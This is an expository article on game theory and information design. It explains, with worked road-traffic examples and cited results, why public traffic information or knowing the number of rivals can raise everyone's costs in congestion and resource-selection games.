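# When More Information Makes Equilibrium Outcomes Worse: Information Design in Resource-Selection Games

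## What is a resource-selection game, and what can its players know?

In a resource-selection game, each of several players picks one resource from a common set, and the cost of a resource to each user depends on how many players picked it. Examples include drivers choosing between roads and programs choosing between servers. These games are the simplest kind of congestion game, a wider class in which a player may use several resources at once, such as the roads along a driver's route. Economists and computer scientists study them because a player who joins a busy resource makes it worse for the others using it, and usually has no reason to take that harm into account.

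Information design, a newer field, studies how someone who controls only what the players learn can change what they do. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys the field. Applied to resource-selection games, it shows that telling every player more about the roads or the other drivers can, counterintuitively, leave every player worse off.

### Four drivers and two roads

*Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz) defines the game by a set of resources, a number of players n, and a cost function w_j for each resource j, where w_j(k) is the cost to each user when k players use that resource. For example, suppose four drivers must each take one of two roads. Road A is short and narrow, and every car on it slows all the others. Road B is long and wide enough never to clog.

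| Cars on the road | Minutes for each driver on road A | Minutes for each driver on road B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 |
| 4 | 40 | 35 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can lower their own cost by switching alone. Here three drivers take A and one takes B. The driver on B would need 40 minutes on A instead of 35, and a driver on A would need 35 on B instead of 30, so no one switches. The social cost, the sum of all players' costs, is 3 × 30 + 35 = 125 minutes.

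Two cars on each road would bring the total travel time down to 110 minutes. But that split is not stable, because a driver who switches from B to A saves 5 minutes. The switch also adds 10 minutes to the trip of each of the two drivers already on A. Those 20 minutes are the externality, the harm that a player's choice does to others and that the player ignores. The switch therefore raises the total by 15 minutes, from 110 to 125.

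Every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which every player picks a resource for certain. *The Value of Ignorance about the Number of Players* (Alon, Meir and Tennenholtz, 2013) credits this result to Robert Rosenthal. The example shows why it holds. Each split of the drivers has a sum, which is the total of the table's entries for both roads, from one car up to the number on each road. With three cars on A and one on B, the sum is 10 + 20 + 30 + 35 = 95. When a single driver switches roads, the sum changes by exactly as much as that driver's time. No driver can therefore save time by leaving the split with the lowest sum, so that split is an equilibrium. Here it is three cars on A and one on B, since every other split has a sum of at least 100.

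The four drivers cannot confer, so they cannot agree on which of them takes road B. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore look at symmetric equilibria, in which all players choose at random with the same probabilities. In the example, each driver takes A with probability 5/6. A driver then expects 2.5 of the other three to be on A, so A takes 35 minutes on average, the same as B, and nobody gains by choosing differently. The expected social cost is 140 minutes, the same as if all four drivers took B.

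When every cost function strictly increases and there are at least two players, exactly one symmetric equilibrium exists. Suppose there were two. The second would put more probability on some resource A and less on another resource B, so A would cost more than in the first equilibrium and B would cost less. Players in the first equilibrium were willing to use B, so B cost them no more than A. In the second equilibrium, B would therefore cost strictly less than A and nobody would use A, which contradicts the assumption that they use it with positive probability.

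Comparisons between results depend on which equilibria are counted. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. For the four drivers, it is 125/110, or about 1.14, if only pure equilibria count, and at least 140/110, or about 1.27, if drivers may also choose at random.

### Pigou's example

The best-known example of the same waste goes back to the economist A. C. Pigou in 1920. Many drivers travel from a suburb to a station, and no single driver affects the traffic. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it.

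With very many small players, the usual solution is the Wardrop equilibrium, a split in which no one could do better by switching. If even a few drivers take the fixed road, the variable road takes less than an hour, so those drivers would do better to switch. In equilibrium, everyone takes the variable road and needs an hour.

A planner who could assign drivers would minimise the average time, x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x². Its derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2, where the average is 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still need an hour and the other half need 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that 4/3 is the worst ratio for any road network with very many small players and costs that rise linearly. With finitely many players the bound is 5/2.

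Every driver in this example is fully informed, so the inefficiency comes from the externality alone, and more knowledge would not remove it. The inefficiency would disappear if drivers falsely believed that the variable road took 2x hours, because they would then split evenly between the roads, which is optimal. Withholding information can sometimes reduce inefficiency slightly in a similar way, without anyone having to believe something false.

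### What players may not know

A driver may not know how many other people are on the road. Formal models represent this with n potential players, of whom k are active. The driver may also be unsure about the roads, such as whether a crash has closed a lane or whether a shortcut exists. Even a driver who knows both may not know which routes the others will take.

Economists call doubt about the facts that affect payoffs fundamental uncertainty, and doubt about what other players will do strategic uncertainty. Reducing fundamental uncertainty can increase strategic uncertainty. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) studies global games, in which players have imperfect information about an underlying economic condition, and shows that the better-informed of two players can end up with the lower payoff. That player knows more about the economy but may be less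 able to predict what the other will do. The paper does not study congestion games, but a driver who has just heard of a crash on road A has a similar problem. The driver knows more about the road but now has to guess how many others heard about the crash.

Most of the theory assumes a common prior, meaning that all players assign the same probabilities to the unknown facts before any news arrives. For instance, they might all assign a probability of 1/2 to roadworks having narrowed road A. A signal is a message that depends on the true state. It is public if all players receive the same message, such as a radio bulletin, and private if they may receive different ones, such as directions sent to each driver's phone.

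A disclosure policy is a rule, announced in advance, that specifies which signals the planner sends in each state. Full disclosure always reveals the state, while under no disclosure the planner says nothing. Alon and colleagues consider threshold signals, which fall between these extremes and reveal only whether the number of participants exceeds some level. If four potential players each take part independently with probability 1/2, an outside observer who hears "more than two" assigns probability 4/5 to three participants and 1/5 to four. A participating player assigns 3/4 and 1/4, because their own participation is evidence that more players are taking part.

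In Bergemann and Morris's model, the designer commits to a policy before the state is realised, and the players then receive their signals and act. Because the players know the policy, they can work out what each message implies, including silence. If a planner looked at the road before deciding what to say, the game would be different, and the drivers would have reason to distrust the message. Bergemann and Morris concede that commitment may be a doubtful assumption in many settings, but defend it as a benchmark.

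They also show that the designer can replace every signal with a recommended action without losing anything, as long as each player does best by following their recommendation (the obedience condition). The result assumes that when there are several equilibria, the players settle on the one the designer prefers.

### Why information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

Suppose now that a single driver has both roads to herself. Road B takes 35 minutes. Road A takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 70 if there are roadworks, and the two are equally likely. A therefore takes 40 minutes on average, so if she doesn't know whether it is clear, she takes B and needs 35 minutes. If she learns before leaving whether A is clear, she takes A when it is and B when it is not, and her trip takes 22.5 minutes on average.

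The argument is general. Without a signal, the driver picks the road with the lowest average cost. A signal lets her pick the best road for each message, and the average of those lowest costs cannot exceed the lowest average cost, because she could always ignore the message and take B. The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967, and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* presents it in terms of utility, where the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

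The argument holds even when the sender's interests differ from the receiver's. In an example that Bergemann and Morris take from earlier work on persuasion, a firm considers an investment that loses 1 in a bad state and earns 0.55 in a good one, and the two states are equally likely. The government wants the firm to invest in either state. Its best policy is to recommend investing whenever the state is good and 55% of the time when it is bad. A firm that follows this advice gains 0.275 on average from the good state and loses 0.275 from the bad one, so it ends up with zero, the same as with no advice. Full disclosure would have given it 0.275. The government can therefore deny the firm the benefit of information, but it cannot make the firm worse off than it would be with no advice.

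Good's proof needs two assumptions. The decision-maker must update beliefs correctly and then choose the best action, and learning the answer must not change what the actions are worth. Schwarz gives cases where the latter fails. The plainest is a reader who learns the villain of a crime novel before deciding whether to read it. In another, a predictor has put money into one of two boxes according to whether she expected the chooser to look out of the window first. There is $2 in the white box if she expected no look, and $1 in the black box if she expected one. A chooser who thinks both equally likely and does not look takes the white box, worth $1 on average. One who looks concludes that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which was worth 50 cents on average beforehand. (This assumes causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they bring about.)

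This failure is common in games with other informed players. For the lone driver, the time on road A in each state is fixed. When other drivers also hear the bulletin, the time depends on how they respond to it, so a driver who ignores the bulletin still faces traffic from those who act on it.

*What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives a small example where the effect can be computed. Two players each choose Left or Right. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if both choose Left. If both choose Right, player 1 wins a point only in the second of two equally likely states.

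| Who knows the state | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 |
| Both players | 1/4 |
| Player 1 only | 1/2 |

When both know the state, player 2 always chooses Right in the first state and concedes nothing. In the second state, each player has to guess the other's choice, and player 1 wins half the time. Learning the state helps player 1 if player 2 doesn't learn it, but hurts player 1 if both do. This game is zero-sum, so player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses. In a congestion game, all players can lose at once.

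Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the usual examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two different games. He shows that if both situations are embedded in one larger game, a player cannot end up worse off when only that player's information improves. This limits the claim that knowledge hurts, but it does not apply to a public announcement, which changes what everyone knows at once.

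In some games, all players gain from more information. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of these games in which only one payoff profile is efficient, so the players have no conflict over which efficient outcome to aim for. The four drivers' game is outside this class because each driver would most like to have road A to themselves.

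### The El Farol bar

Much of the literature on self-defeating forecasts starts from the El Farol problem, which Arthur (1994) introduced in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot confer, and they know only how many came in past weeks. This is a resource-selection game with two resources, the bar and home, and only the bar gets worse as more people choose it. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets describes it as one case of the general problem of how people divide a scarce resource among themselves.

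The players here don't know one another's plans, and they can't learn them from any shared forecast, because a forecast that everyone believes turns out wrong. If they all expect few to go, they all go, and if they all expect most to go, nobody does.

Arthur simulated the problem by giving each of the 100 agents its own random handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60 in every run. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and about 60% predicted less than 60, though agents kept switching rules. Arthur attributes this to errors correcting themselves. If 70% of the rules predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come, which would favor the rules that had predicted about 30.

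Although attendance averaged 60, many evenings were still bad because attendance kept moving above and below the limit. The result also depends on the agents having different rules. Arthur left open what would happen if they all had the same ones. With the same rules and the same record of attendance, they would all trust the same forecast, and the bar would be either full or empty.

Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that in 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the Minority Game, in which players win by being on the less crowded of two sides. The El Farol problem differs from the road works case in that a forecast of attendance can become false because people believe it, whereas a report that works have closed a lane stays true however drivers respond.

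## Why can telling everyone the truth raise everyone's cost?

Transport researchers have known for decades that accurate traffic news can make congestion worse. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) calls it well established that more information can hurt a road network's performance. The effect can occur with just two roads and a quadratic cost.

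### One announcement on two roads

Many drivers, each a negligible share of traffic, split between roads A and B. If a share x takes A and the remaining share y takes B, the trip lasts 1 + t + x² hours on A and 1 + y² hours on B. The unknown t is −1/2 on good days and +1/2 on bad days. All drivers know that good and bad days are equally likely.

If nobody knows t, the drivers can only go by its average, which is zero. The roads then look identical, half the drivers take each, and a trip takes 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 hours on average.

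Now suppose a radio bulletin announces t to everyone each morning. On a good day, the two roads take equally long when 1 − 1/2 + x² = 1 + (1 − x)², which gives x = 3/4. Three quarters of the drivers therefore take A, and every trip takes 1.0625 hours. On a bad day, three quarters take B and every trip takes 1.5625 hours. The average is 1.3125 hours. Although the bulletin is true and free, it adds 5% to everyone's expected travel time. The value of ignorance, meaning how much lower the cost is when a fact stays hidden, is 0.0625 hours here, just under four minutes.

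| | Share on the better road | Average trip in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows t | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| Everyone knows t | 3/4 | 1.3125 |
| A planner who knows t assigns the drivers | 7/12 | 1.2292 |

The bulletin is useful information, because a planner who knew t could improve on the even split. If a share s of all drivers moves from the worse road to the better one, avoiding the worse road saves s/2 hours on average, but the uneven traffic adds 3s². The average trip then takes 1.25 − s/2 + 3s² hours, which is lowest at s = 1/12, with 7/12 of the drivers on the better road. Any shift smaller than 1/6 beats the even split, but informed drivers shift by 1/4, three times the best amount, which makes the average trip longer than under the even split.

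Too many drivers switch to the better road because each ignores the externality, which is the delay they cause other drivers. At the planner's split, a driver who switches saves 20 minutes but adds 20 minutes to the other drivers' total travel time. Each further switch adds more time than it saves, but drivers keep switching until the two roads take equally long. The last driver to switch saves nothing and adds an hour to the others' total.

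Once everyone else follows the bulletin, a driver gains nothing by ignoring it. Both roads take the same time on any given day, so always taking A or always taking B also averages 1.3125 hours. If the others split evenly and only one driver knew t, that driver would take A on good days, in 0.75 hours, and B on bad days, in 1.25 hours, for an average of one hour. Compared with nobody hearing the bulletin, hearing it alone therefore saves a driver 15 minutes on average, while broadcasting it to everyone lengthens each driver's average trip by about four minutes. De Palma, Lindsey and Picard (2008), in *Risk aversion, the value of information and traffic equilibrium*, prove that when drivers choose between a safe road and a risky one, a driver always gains more from private information than from free public information.

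### The shape of the cost function

The harm in this example comes from the square in the cost function. To see this, replace x² with any continuous, increasing function f, so that A costs f(x) + t and B costs f(y), and let t be symmetric around zero, so that each value is as likely as its negative. (The constant 1 makes no difference.)

Without news, half the drivers take each road and expect a cost of f(1/2). With news, suppose a share 1/2 + d takes B when A is worse by t. Equilibrium requires f(1/2 + d) = f(1/2 − d) + t. The left side rises with d and the right side falls, so only one d solves the equation. By symmetry, a share 1/2 − d takes B when A is better by t.

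In either case, every driver has the same cost as the drivers on B, and t does not appear in the cost of B. Informed drivers therefore have a cost of f(1/2 + d) in one state and f(1/2 − d) in the other, while uninformed drivers have a cost of f(1/2). By Jensen's inequality, informing drivers raises their average cost if f is strictly convex, meaning each extra car adds more delay than the one before. It lowers their average cost if f is strictly concave, meaning each extra car adds less delay than the one before, and makes no difference if f is linear, meaning every car adds the same delay.

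The bulletin makes traffic on B vary from day to day but leaves its average at one half. Because travel time on B is convex in traffic, crowded days add more to the average travel time than quiet days take off. Drivers on A do no better, because in equilibrium A takes as long as B.

With t = ±1/2 and the constant 1 put back, the numbers are as follows.

| Delay from congestion | Cost if nobody knows t | Cost if everyone knows t | Change |
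|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1.707 | 1.661 | −2.7% |
| x | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x² | 1.25 | 1.3125 | +5% |
| x³ | 1.125 | 1.258 | +11.8% |

The proof assumes that both roads carry traffic in every state. When the difference between the roads is large enough, all informed drivers take the better one, and a larger difference cannot add to the crowding. In the quadratic case with t = ±T, and a constant large enough to keep travel times positive, informing everyone raises average travel time by T²/4 for any T up to 1. At T = 1, all drivers are on the better road and the increase peaks at 0.25. The increase then shrinks, and once T exceeds 1.5, informing everyone lowers average travel time. The concern is therefore with small and medium differences, and drivers should still be told when a road is closed.

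*Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two roads, one costing x² and the other x² + 1, where x is the share of drivers on that road. Drivers don't know which road is which, and both possibilities are equally likely. If they find out, they all take the lower-cost road, and each driver's cost is 1. Without that information they split evenly, and the expected cost is only 3/4. Revealing the truth does the most harm when the constant added to the second road is 1, as it is here.

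### Linear costs and other kinds of shock

For linear costs, Griesbach and colleagues extend the result to networks with more than two roads. They assume that all drivers share one origin and one destination, and that only the constant part of each road's cost is uncertain. If the network is series-parallel (built by joining roads end to end or side by side), no public signal does better than full disclosure. For every other kind of network, they construct costs for which full disclosure is not the best policy.

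The guarantee also fails if some drivers have no choice of route. In another of the paper's examples, half the drivers must take road 1 and the other half may take either road. The two states are equally likely.

| | Cost of road 1 with share x | Cost of road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | x | 1 |
| State 2 | x + 1 | 1/2 |

Without news, the flexible drivers take road 2 at an expected cost of 3/4, while the others have road 1 to themselves at an expected cost of 1. With news, the flexible drivers join road 1 in the first state. Their average cost stays at 3/4, but the average cost for the drivers who have no choice rises to 1.25, and the average over everyone rises from 0.875 to 1. For linear costs, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, so the average cost under full disclosure is never more than a third above the planner's optimum. Since the average cost without news can't be below that optimum,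 full disclosure can raise it by at most a third.

All these shocks add a fixed delay, but an accident that closes a lane reduces capacity, so each additional car adds more delay. Suppose A takes s·x hours and B takes y hours, with s equal to 1 or 3 with equal probability. Uninformed drivers treat s as 2, put a third of the traffic on A and average 2/3 of an hour. Informed drivers take s/(s + 1) hours, which is 1/2 or 3/4 and averages 5/8. Information lowers the average travel time here, even though travel times are linear in traffic, because s/(s + 1) is concave in s.

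In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014) work out the theory for two roads with both kinds of shock. They find that information is more likely to do harm when travel cost functions are convex, when the roads differ appreciably in free-flow cost (the cost of an empty road), and when shocks are of similar size on both roads and tend to occur together. *Effect of Pre-Trip Information in a Traffic Network with Stochastic Travel Conditions* (2025) summarises their results as also showing that information always helps if costs are linear and the two roads' capacities vary independently.

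A companion paper of the same title by Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014) predicts more specifically that information raises total expected cost if free-flow costs differ, cost functions are convex and capacities are perfectly correlated. Information can therefore matter even when a shock hits both roads equally. For example, let A take s·x² hours and B take 1 + s·y², where s is 1 in good weather and 3 in bad weather, with equal probability. Uninformed drivers put 3/4 of the traffic on A and need 1.125 hours on average. Informed drivers all take A in good weather and need one hour. In bad weather, a third of them take B, and everyone needs 1 hour and 20 minutes. Their average is about 1.167 hours, so the forecast adds two and a half minutes to the average trip.

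More generally, if an empty B takes c hours longer than an empty A, informed drivers need s/4 + c/2 + c²/(4s) hours as long as both roads carry traffic. The last term is convex in s, so when s varies, the term's average exceeds its value at the average s. The term is zero when c is zero, so informing drivers does harm only if the empty roads have different travel times. With linear congestion, informed drivers need s/2 + c/2 hours, and news about the weather makes no difference to the average travel time.

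### What informed drivers minimise

A more general argument also shows why good information can produce bad outcomes. For the four drivers on two roads, the split with the lowest sum of table entries was an equilibrium. With very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, an integral replaces that sum. One integrates each road's travel time from zero up to its actual traffic, then adds the results. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016), which is mainly about how learning of new roads can harm drivers, calls this total the potential function. The paper credits work from the 1950s with the result that a Wardrop equilibrium minimises this function.

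In the quadratic example, the potential is tx + x³/3 + y³/3, leaving out the constant 1. Its derivative with respect to x is the travel time on A minus the travel time on B, so the potential is lowest where the two roads take equally long. Griesbach and colleagues note that the same holds under uncertainty with expected costs.

Public information can therefore never raise the expected potential. Good's argument for the lone decision-maker applies, with the potential in place of her cost, because informed drivers minimise the potential in each state separately instead of only on average. In the example, the expected potential falls from 0.083 to 0.021.

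But the social cost, again leaving out the constant, is tx + x³ + y³, which gives congestion three times the weight that the potential does. In terms of the share s that moves to the better road, equilibrium minimises s² − s/2, while the planner minimises 3s² − s/2. The bulletin brings drivers closer to the minimum of the potential, which falls by 0.0625. However, the congestion that the potential leaves out grows by 0.125, so the social cost rises by 0.0625.

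The argument extends to drivers with different sources of traffic information. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018) show in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* that equilibrium in this case minimises a weighted version of the potential. As drivers switch to a service with few subscribers, the potential falls until the service reaches a certain size, then stays level. Here too, a lower potential does not guarantee a shorter average trip.

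In effect, the drivers act like a team trying to minimise the potential, although none of them has that aim. Information is good for teams because their members all receive the same payoff, so only one payoff profile is efficient, as Bassan and colleagues' condition requires.

That single profile must give every player their highest possible payoff. No player can then gain by deviating, so it is an equilibrium. Players with more information can still do anything they could do with less, so no equilibrium under poorer information can give anyone a higher payoff. Under the theorem, better-informed players can still end up in a worse equilibrium, as members of a team may if each waits for another to move first.

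Bassan and colleagues also show that the condition is hard to relax. For any set of feasible payoffs (a convex polyhedron) that contains more than one efficient profile, they can construct a game with those payoffs in which some player would prefer everyone to have less information. The two-road game fails the condition for the same reason as the four drivers' game. Under the planner's split on a good day, drivers on A take about 50 minutes and drivers on B about 70.

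Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, repeat an example from Bassan and colleagues in which shared knowledge hurts two players in a game that doesn't involve roads. The players take turns guessing the colour of a card, and the second hears the first one's guess. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they guess differently, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player picks the opposite colour and both expect $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. A player who alone named the wrong colour would get nothing, so neither does, although together they would then earn $6 instead of $4.

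### Forecasts that are only partly right

De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) questioned the presumption that traffic guidance systems necessarily reduce congestion. In their model of the morning rush hour, commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes, whose capacities vary unpredictably. Telling all drivers the exact capacities lowers expected travel costs, but imperfect information does not always lower them, because drivers may change their departure times in ways that worsen congestion.

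The finding about perfect information seems to conflict with the quadratic example, in which a perfectly accurate bulletin does harm. The difference probably comes from the type of congestion. In the standard model of a rush-hour bottleneck, each commuter's equilibrium cost rises in proportion to the number of commuters, so it lacks the curvature that makes the bulletin harmful in the quadratic example.

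Still, a choice between two roads can produce the same pattern even when departure times are fixed. Let A take 2 + t + x² hours and B take 2 + y², where t is −2 or +2 with equal probability. Without a forecast, the drivers split evenly and need 2.25 hours. With a perfect forecast, they all take the better road, which takes 1 hour on good days and 3 on bad days, or 2 hours on average.

Now suppose the forecast is right only three times in four. A forecast of a good day then lowers the expected value of t to −1, and a forecast of a bad day raises it to +1. Either change is just large enough to send everyone to the road that the forecast favours. Drivers then expect the trip to take 2 hours after a good forecast and 3 hours after a bad one, which averages 2.5 hours. The imperfect forecast therefore makes the average trip longer than it would be with no forecast, even though a perfect forecast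 would make it shorter.

| Forecast | Average trip in hours |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| Right 3 times in 4 | 2.5 |
| Right 7 times in 8 | 2.25 |
| Always right | 2 |

A forecast that is better than a coin toss but right less than 7 times in 8 makes the trip longer, because it leads drivers to crowd together but is wrong too often for the better road to make up for the crowding. Improving a traffic service may therefore lengthen trips before it shortens them. In the original example, with t = ±1/2, every informative public forecast makes trips longer, so the best public policy is to give no forecast. A planner who can send different recommendations to different drivers can do better, and can even reach the 7/12 split.

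### Information that destroys insurance

The working-paper version of the rush-hour study, *Does Providing Information to Drivers Reduce Traffic Congestion?*, cites an older economic argument from Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Hirshleifer asks what it is worth to know in advance something that everyone will eventually find out, such as next year's weather.

He begins with identical people who can trade but not produce anything. Each has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 units next year, with probability 0.6, or 80. They can buy and sell claims to corn that pay out in only one of the two cases. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell their bad-harvest claims, which are now worthless, at the old price and buy enough good-harvest claims to raise next year's consumption from 200 units to 333. But if everyone learns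 it at once, only the prices change. Nobody can gain by trading, because all have the same corn and the same beliefs, so the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

When people differ in what they own, the forecast can make them worse off. Suppose one farmer harvests two tonnes in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while for a neighbour it is the other way round. If wet and dry years are equally likely, they can agree to share and be sure of one tonne each. If they hear the forecast before agreeing, the one who expects a harvest has no reason to share it. Each still gets one tonne on average, but now risks having nothing. Hirshleifer concludes that risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

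The forecast does no harm if it arrives after the farmers have made a binding agreement. It can also help if they can still change what they plant, and that gain must be weighed against any insurance lost. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper on economies without formal insurance contracts, studies a similar trade-off. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder to share risks through the market. The paper sets out when the second effect outweighs the first, making even free and precise information undesirable.

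The forecast hurts the farmers only because they dislike risk, since it doesn't reduce the total amount of corn. The drivers in the quadratic example, however, lose time on average, whatever they think about risk.

On real roads, the two kinds of loss can add up. Without the bulletin, a driver on B always needs 1.25 hours. With it, the driver needs 1.0625 hours on some days and 1.5625 on others, so the trip is longer on average and less predictable. In the model of De Palma and colleagues, the most cautious drivers take the safe road every day, and on bad days informed drivers leave the risky road and crowd onto it too. Sufficiently risk-averse drivers are worse off with the information, even though each of them might be willing to pay for it. If enough drivers are this risk-averse, the total value of the information is negative.

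## Are players better off not knowing how many rivals they face?

Ashlagi and colleagues proved in 2006 that hiding the number of drivers can shorten everyone's trip when drivers prepare for the worst. This holds even if travel times rise linearly with traffic, in which case news of a fixed delay need not change the average travel time.

### Preparing for the worst case

In their model, an active player knows the cost functions and n, the number of potential players, but not k, the number who are active. Players have no probabilities for k, so they cannot minimise an average cost. The paper assumes instead that they minimise the highest expected cost they could face. In a safety-level equilibrium, every player does this while taking the other players' strategies as given. Players are therefore cautious only about who is active, and don't assume that all their rivals will pick the same resource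 as they do.

Suppose that every other potential player, if active, chooses among the resources with fixed probabilities. Costs never fall when more players use a resource, so each resource, and any random choice between resources, has its highest expected cost when all n − 1 others are active. To minimize this worst-case cost, an active player therefore chooses as if all n − 1 others were active, as in a game where everyone knows that there are n players. Since this holds for every player, the safety-level equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the n-player game. When costs strictly increase, only one of these is symmetric.

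The players' actual costs still depend on k. The four drivers in the earlier example take 140 minutes in total when they know their number and choose at random. Suppose instead that seven people own cars and only these four are driving today, but none of them knows this. Each plans for the worst case, in which all six others drive. If each of the others takes A with probability p, A would then take 10 + 60p minutes on average, which equals B's 35 minutes when p is 5/12. Because only three others are driving, A actually takes 22.5 minutes on average. The expected total is about 119 minutes, which is 21 less than when the drivers know their number and also less than the 125 minutes of the pure equilibrium.

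### How much ignorance saves

For the general result, let each resource j cost w_j(1) to a lone user, and let each further user add d_j, which is positive. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that for large enough k, players who know only n never pay more on average than players who know k. They pay strictly less unless all resources cost a lone user the same. The proof uses three sums over the resources:

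- A is the sum of 1/d_j.
- B is the sum of w_j(1)/d_j.
- L is the sum of w_j(1)²/d_j.

In the n-player equilibrium, every resource in use has the same expected cost, c_n. If each player picks resource j with probability p_j, then w_j(1) + (n − 1)d_j p_j = c_n, so p_j = (c_n − w_j(1)) / ((n − 1)d_j). Since these probabilities add up to 1, c_n = (n − 1 + B)/A. By the same reasoning, players who know k have an expected cost of c_k = (k − 1 + B)/A.

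Now let only k players turn up, all using the n-player probabilities. Each resource j has (n − k)p_j fewer users on average than the players prepared for, so it costs c_n − (n − k)d_j p_j. A player picks j with probability p_j and therefore pays c_n minus (n − k) times the sum of d_j p_j². Substituting the formula for p_j turns that sum into

1/A + (LA − B²) / (A(n − 1)²).

The first term, multiplied by n − k, is exactly the difference between c_n and c_k, so it cancels when one compares the result with c_k. What remains is the saving from ignorance:

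(n − k)(LA − B²) / (A(n − 1)²).

The quantity LA − B² equals the sum of (w_i(1) − w_j(1))² / (d_i d_j) over all pairs of resources. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the cost to a lone user, w_i(1), is the same for every resource. In that case the equilibrium probabilities don't depend on n, so not knowing n does not change the outcome.

For a fixed k, the saving is proportional to (n − k)/(n − 1)². The derivative with respect to n is zero when n − 1 = 2(n − k), so the saving peaks at n = 2k − 1.

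Suppose that, with x users, one resource costs each user x and the other costs each user x + 1. Then A = 2, B = 3 and L = 5, so LA − B² = 1. With three active players, the costs are as follows.

| What the players know | Probability of choosing the cheaper resource | Cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 players | 0.750 | 2.5 |
| At most 4 | 0.667 | 2.444 |
| At most 5 | 0.625 | 2.4375 |
| At most 10 | 0.556 | 2.457 |
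| At most 100 | 0.505 | 2.495 |

Cautious players use the lower-cost resource less because they expect a crowd there. With five potential players, they shift away from it by exactly the right amount, but with a hundred, they nearly ignore the difference between the resources, and the cost returns towards 2.5.

The theorem requires a large enough k because its proof assumes that every resource is in use. A player who knows that nobody else is active chooses the lower-cost resource and has a cost of 1. A lone player who prepares for four rivals chooses that resource with probability only 5/8 and has an average cost of 1.375.

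With fixed cost functions, the saving also becomes very small in large groups. Its maximum is (LA − B²)/(4A(k − 1)) per player, or about 0.001 on a cost of 51 with 100 active players in the example. The four drivers save far more, about 15%, by not knowing how many rivals they face, because an empty road A is so much faster than road B.

### Why the saving peaks at 2k − 1

A planner who had to give all k players the same probabilities would minimise the sum of p_j(w_j(1) + (k − 1)d_j p_j). At the minimum, w_j(1) + 2(k − 1)d_j p_j is the same for every resource. Players who each prepare for n − 1 rivals instead equalise w_j(1) + (n − 1)d_j p_j. The two conditions coincide when n − 1 = 2(k − 1), that is, when each player prepares for twice as many rivals as there really are.

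The extra (k − 1)d_j p_j is the externality. Someone who joins resource j adds d_j to the cost of every other player there, and each of the k − 1 others is there with probability p_j. An optimal toll would equal this amount, so players who count every rival twice behave as if they had to pay it.

The same algebra shows why even extreme caution does no harm here. The probabilities change in proportion to 1/(n − 1), and the cost is quadratic in the probabilities, so it is symmetric around the best value of 1/(n − 1), which is 1/(2(k − 1)). Knowing the number gives 1/(k − 1), and an unlimited n gives zero. These are equally far from the best value, so they lead to the same cost.

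All this assumes that the players cannot coordinate. If the three players in the example could agree that two take the cheaper resource and one the other, each would pay only 2, and nobody would want to switch. Five potential players could agree in advance that three of them take the cheaper resource and two the other, which is an equilibrium of the five-player game. If a random three of the five then turned up, they would pay 2.2 on average rather than 2, so players who can coordinate would be worse off not knowing how many rivals they face.

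Counting rivals twice can also worsen the worst equilibrium in congestion games where players use several resources at once. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, let each player multiply the number of rivals on a resource by a factor ρ. With linear costs, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is at worst 5/2 when ρ is 1 and 3 when ρ is 2. This worst-case value is lowest, at 2.155, when players undercount their rivals, with ρ at about 0.625.

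*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) offers an explanation based on altruism, which affects behaviour in the same way as a ρ above 1. One player's move may affect many others, and altruists give those others more weight, so they may stay in a bad arrangement that selfish players would leave.

Resource-selection games are more favourable if all players have the same options and costs are linear. Chen and colleagues report that the bound for pure equilibria then falls from 4/3 to 1 as players go from selfish to fully altruistic. But they also show that, at any level of altruism, an equilibrium in which players randomise can have almost twice the optimal cost. The doubling argument therefore works for the symmetric equilibrium of Ashlagi and colleagues, but not for every equilibrium.

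### Players who can split their load

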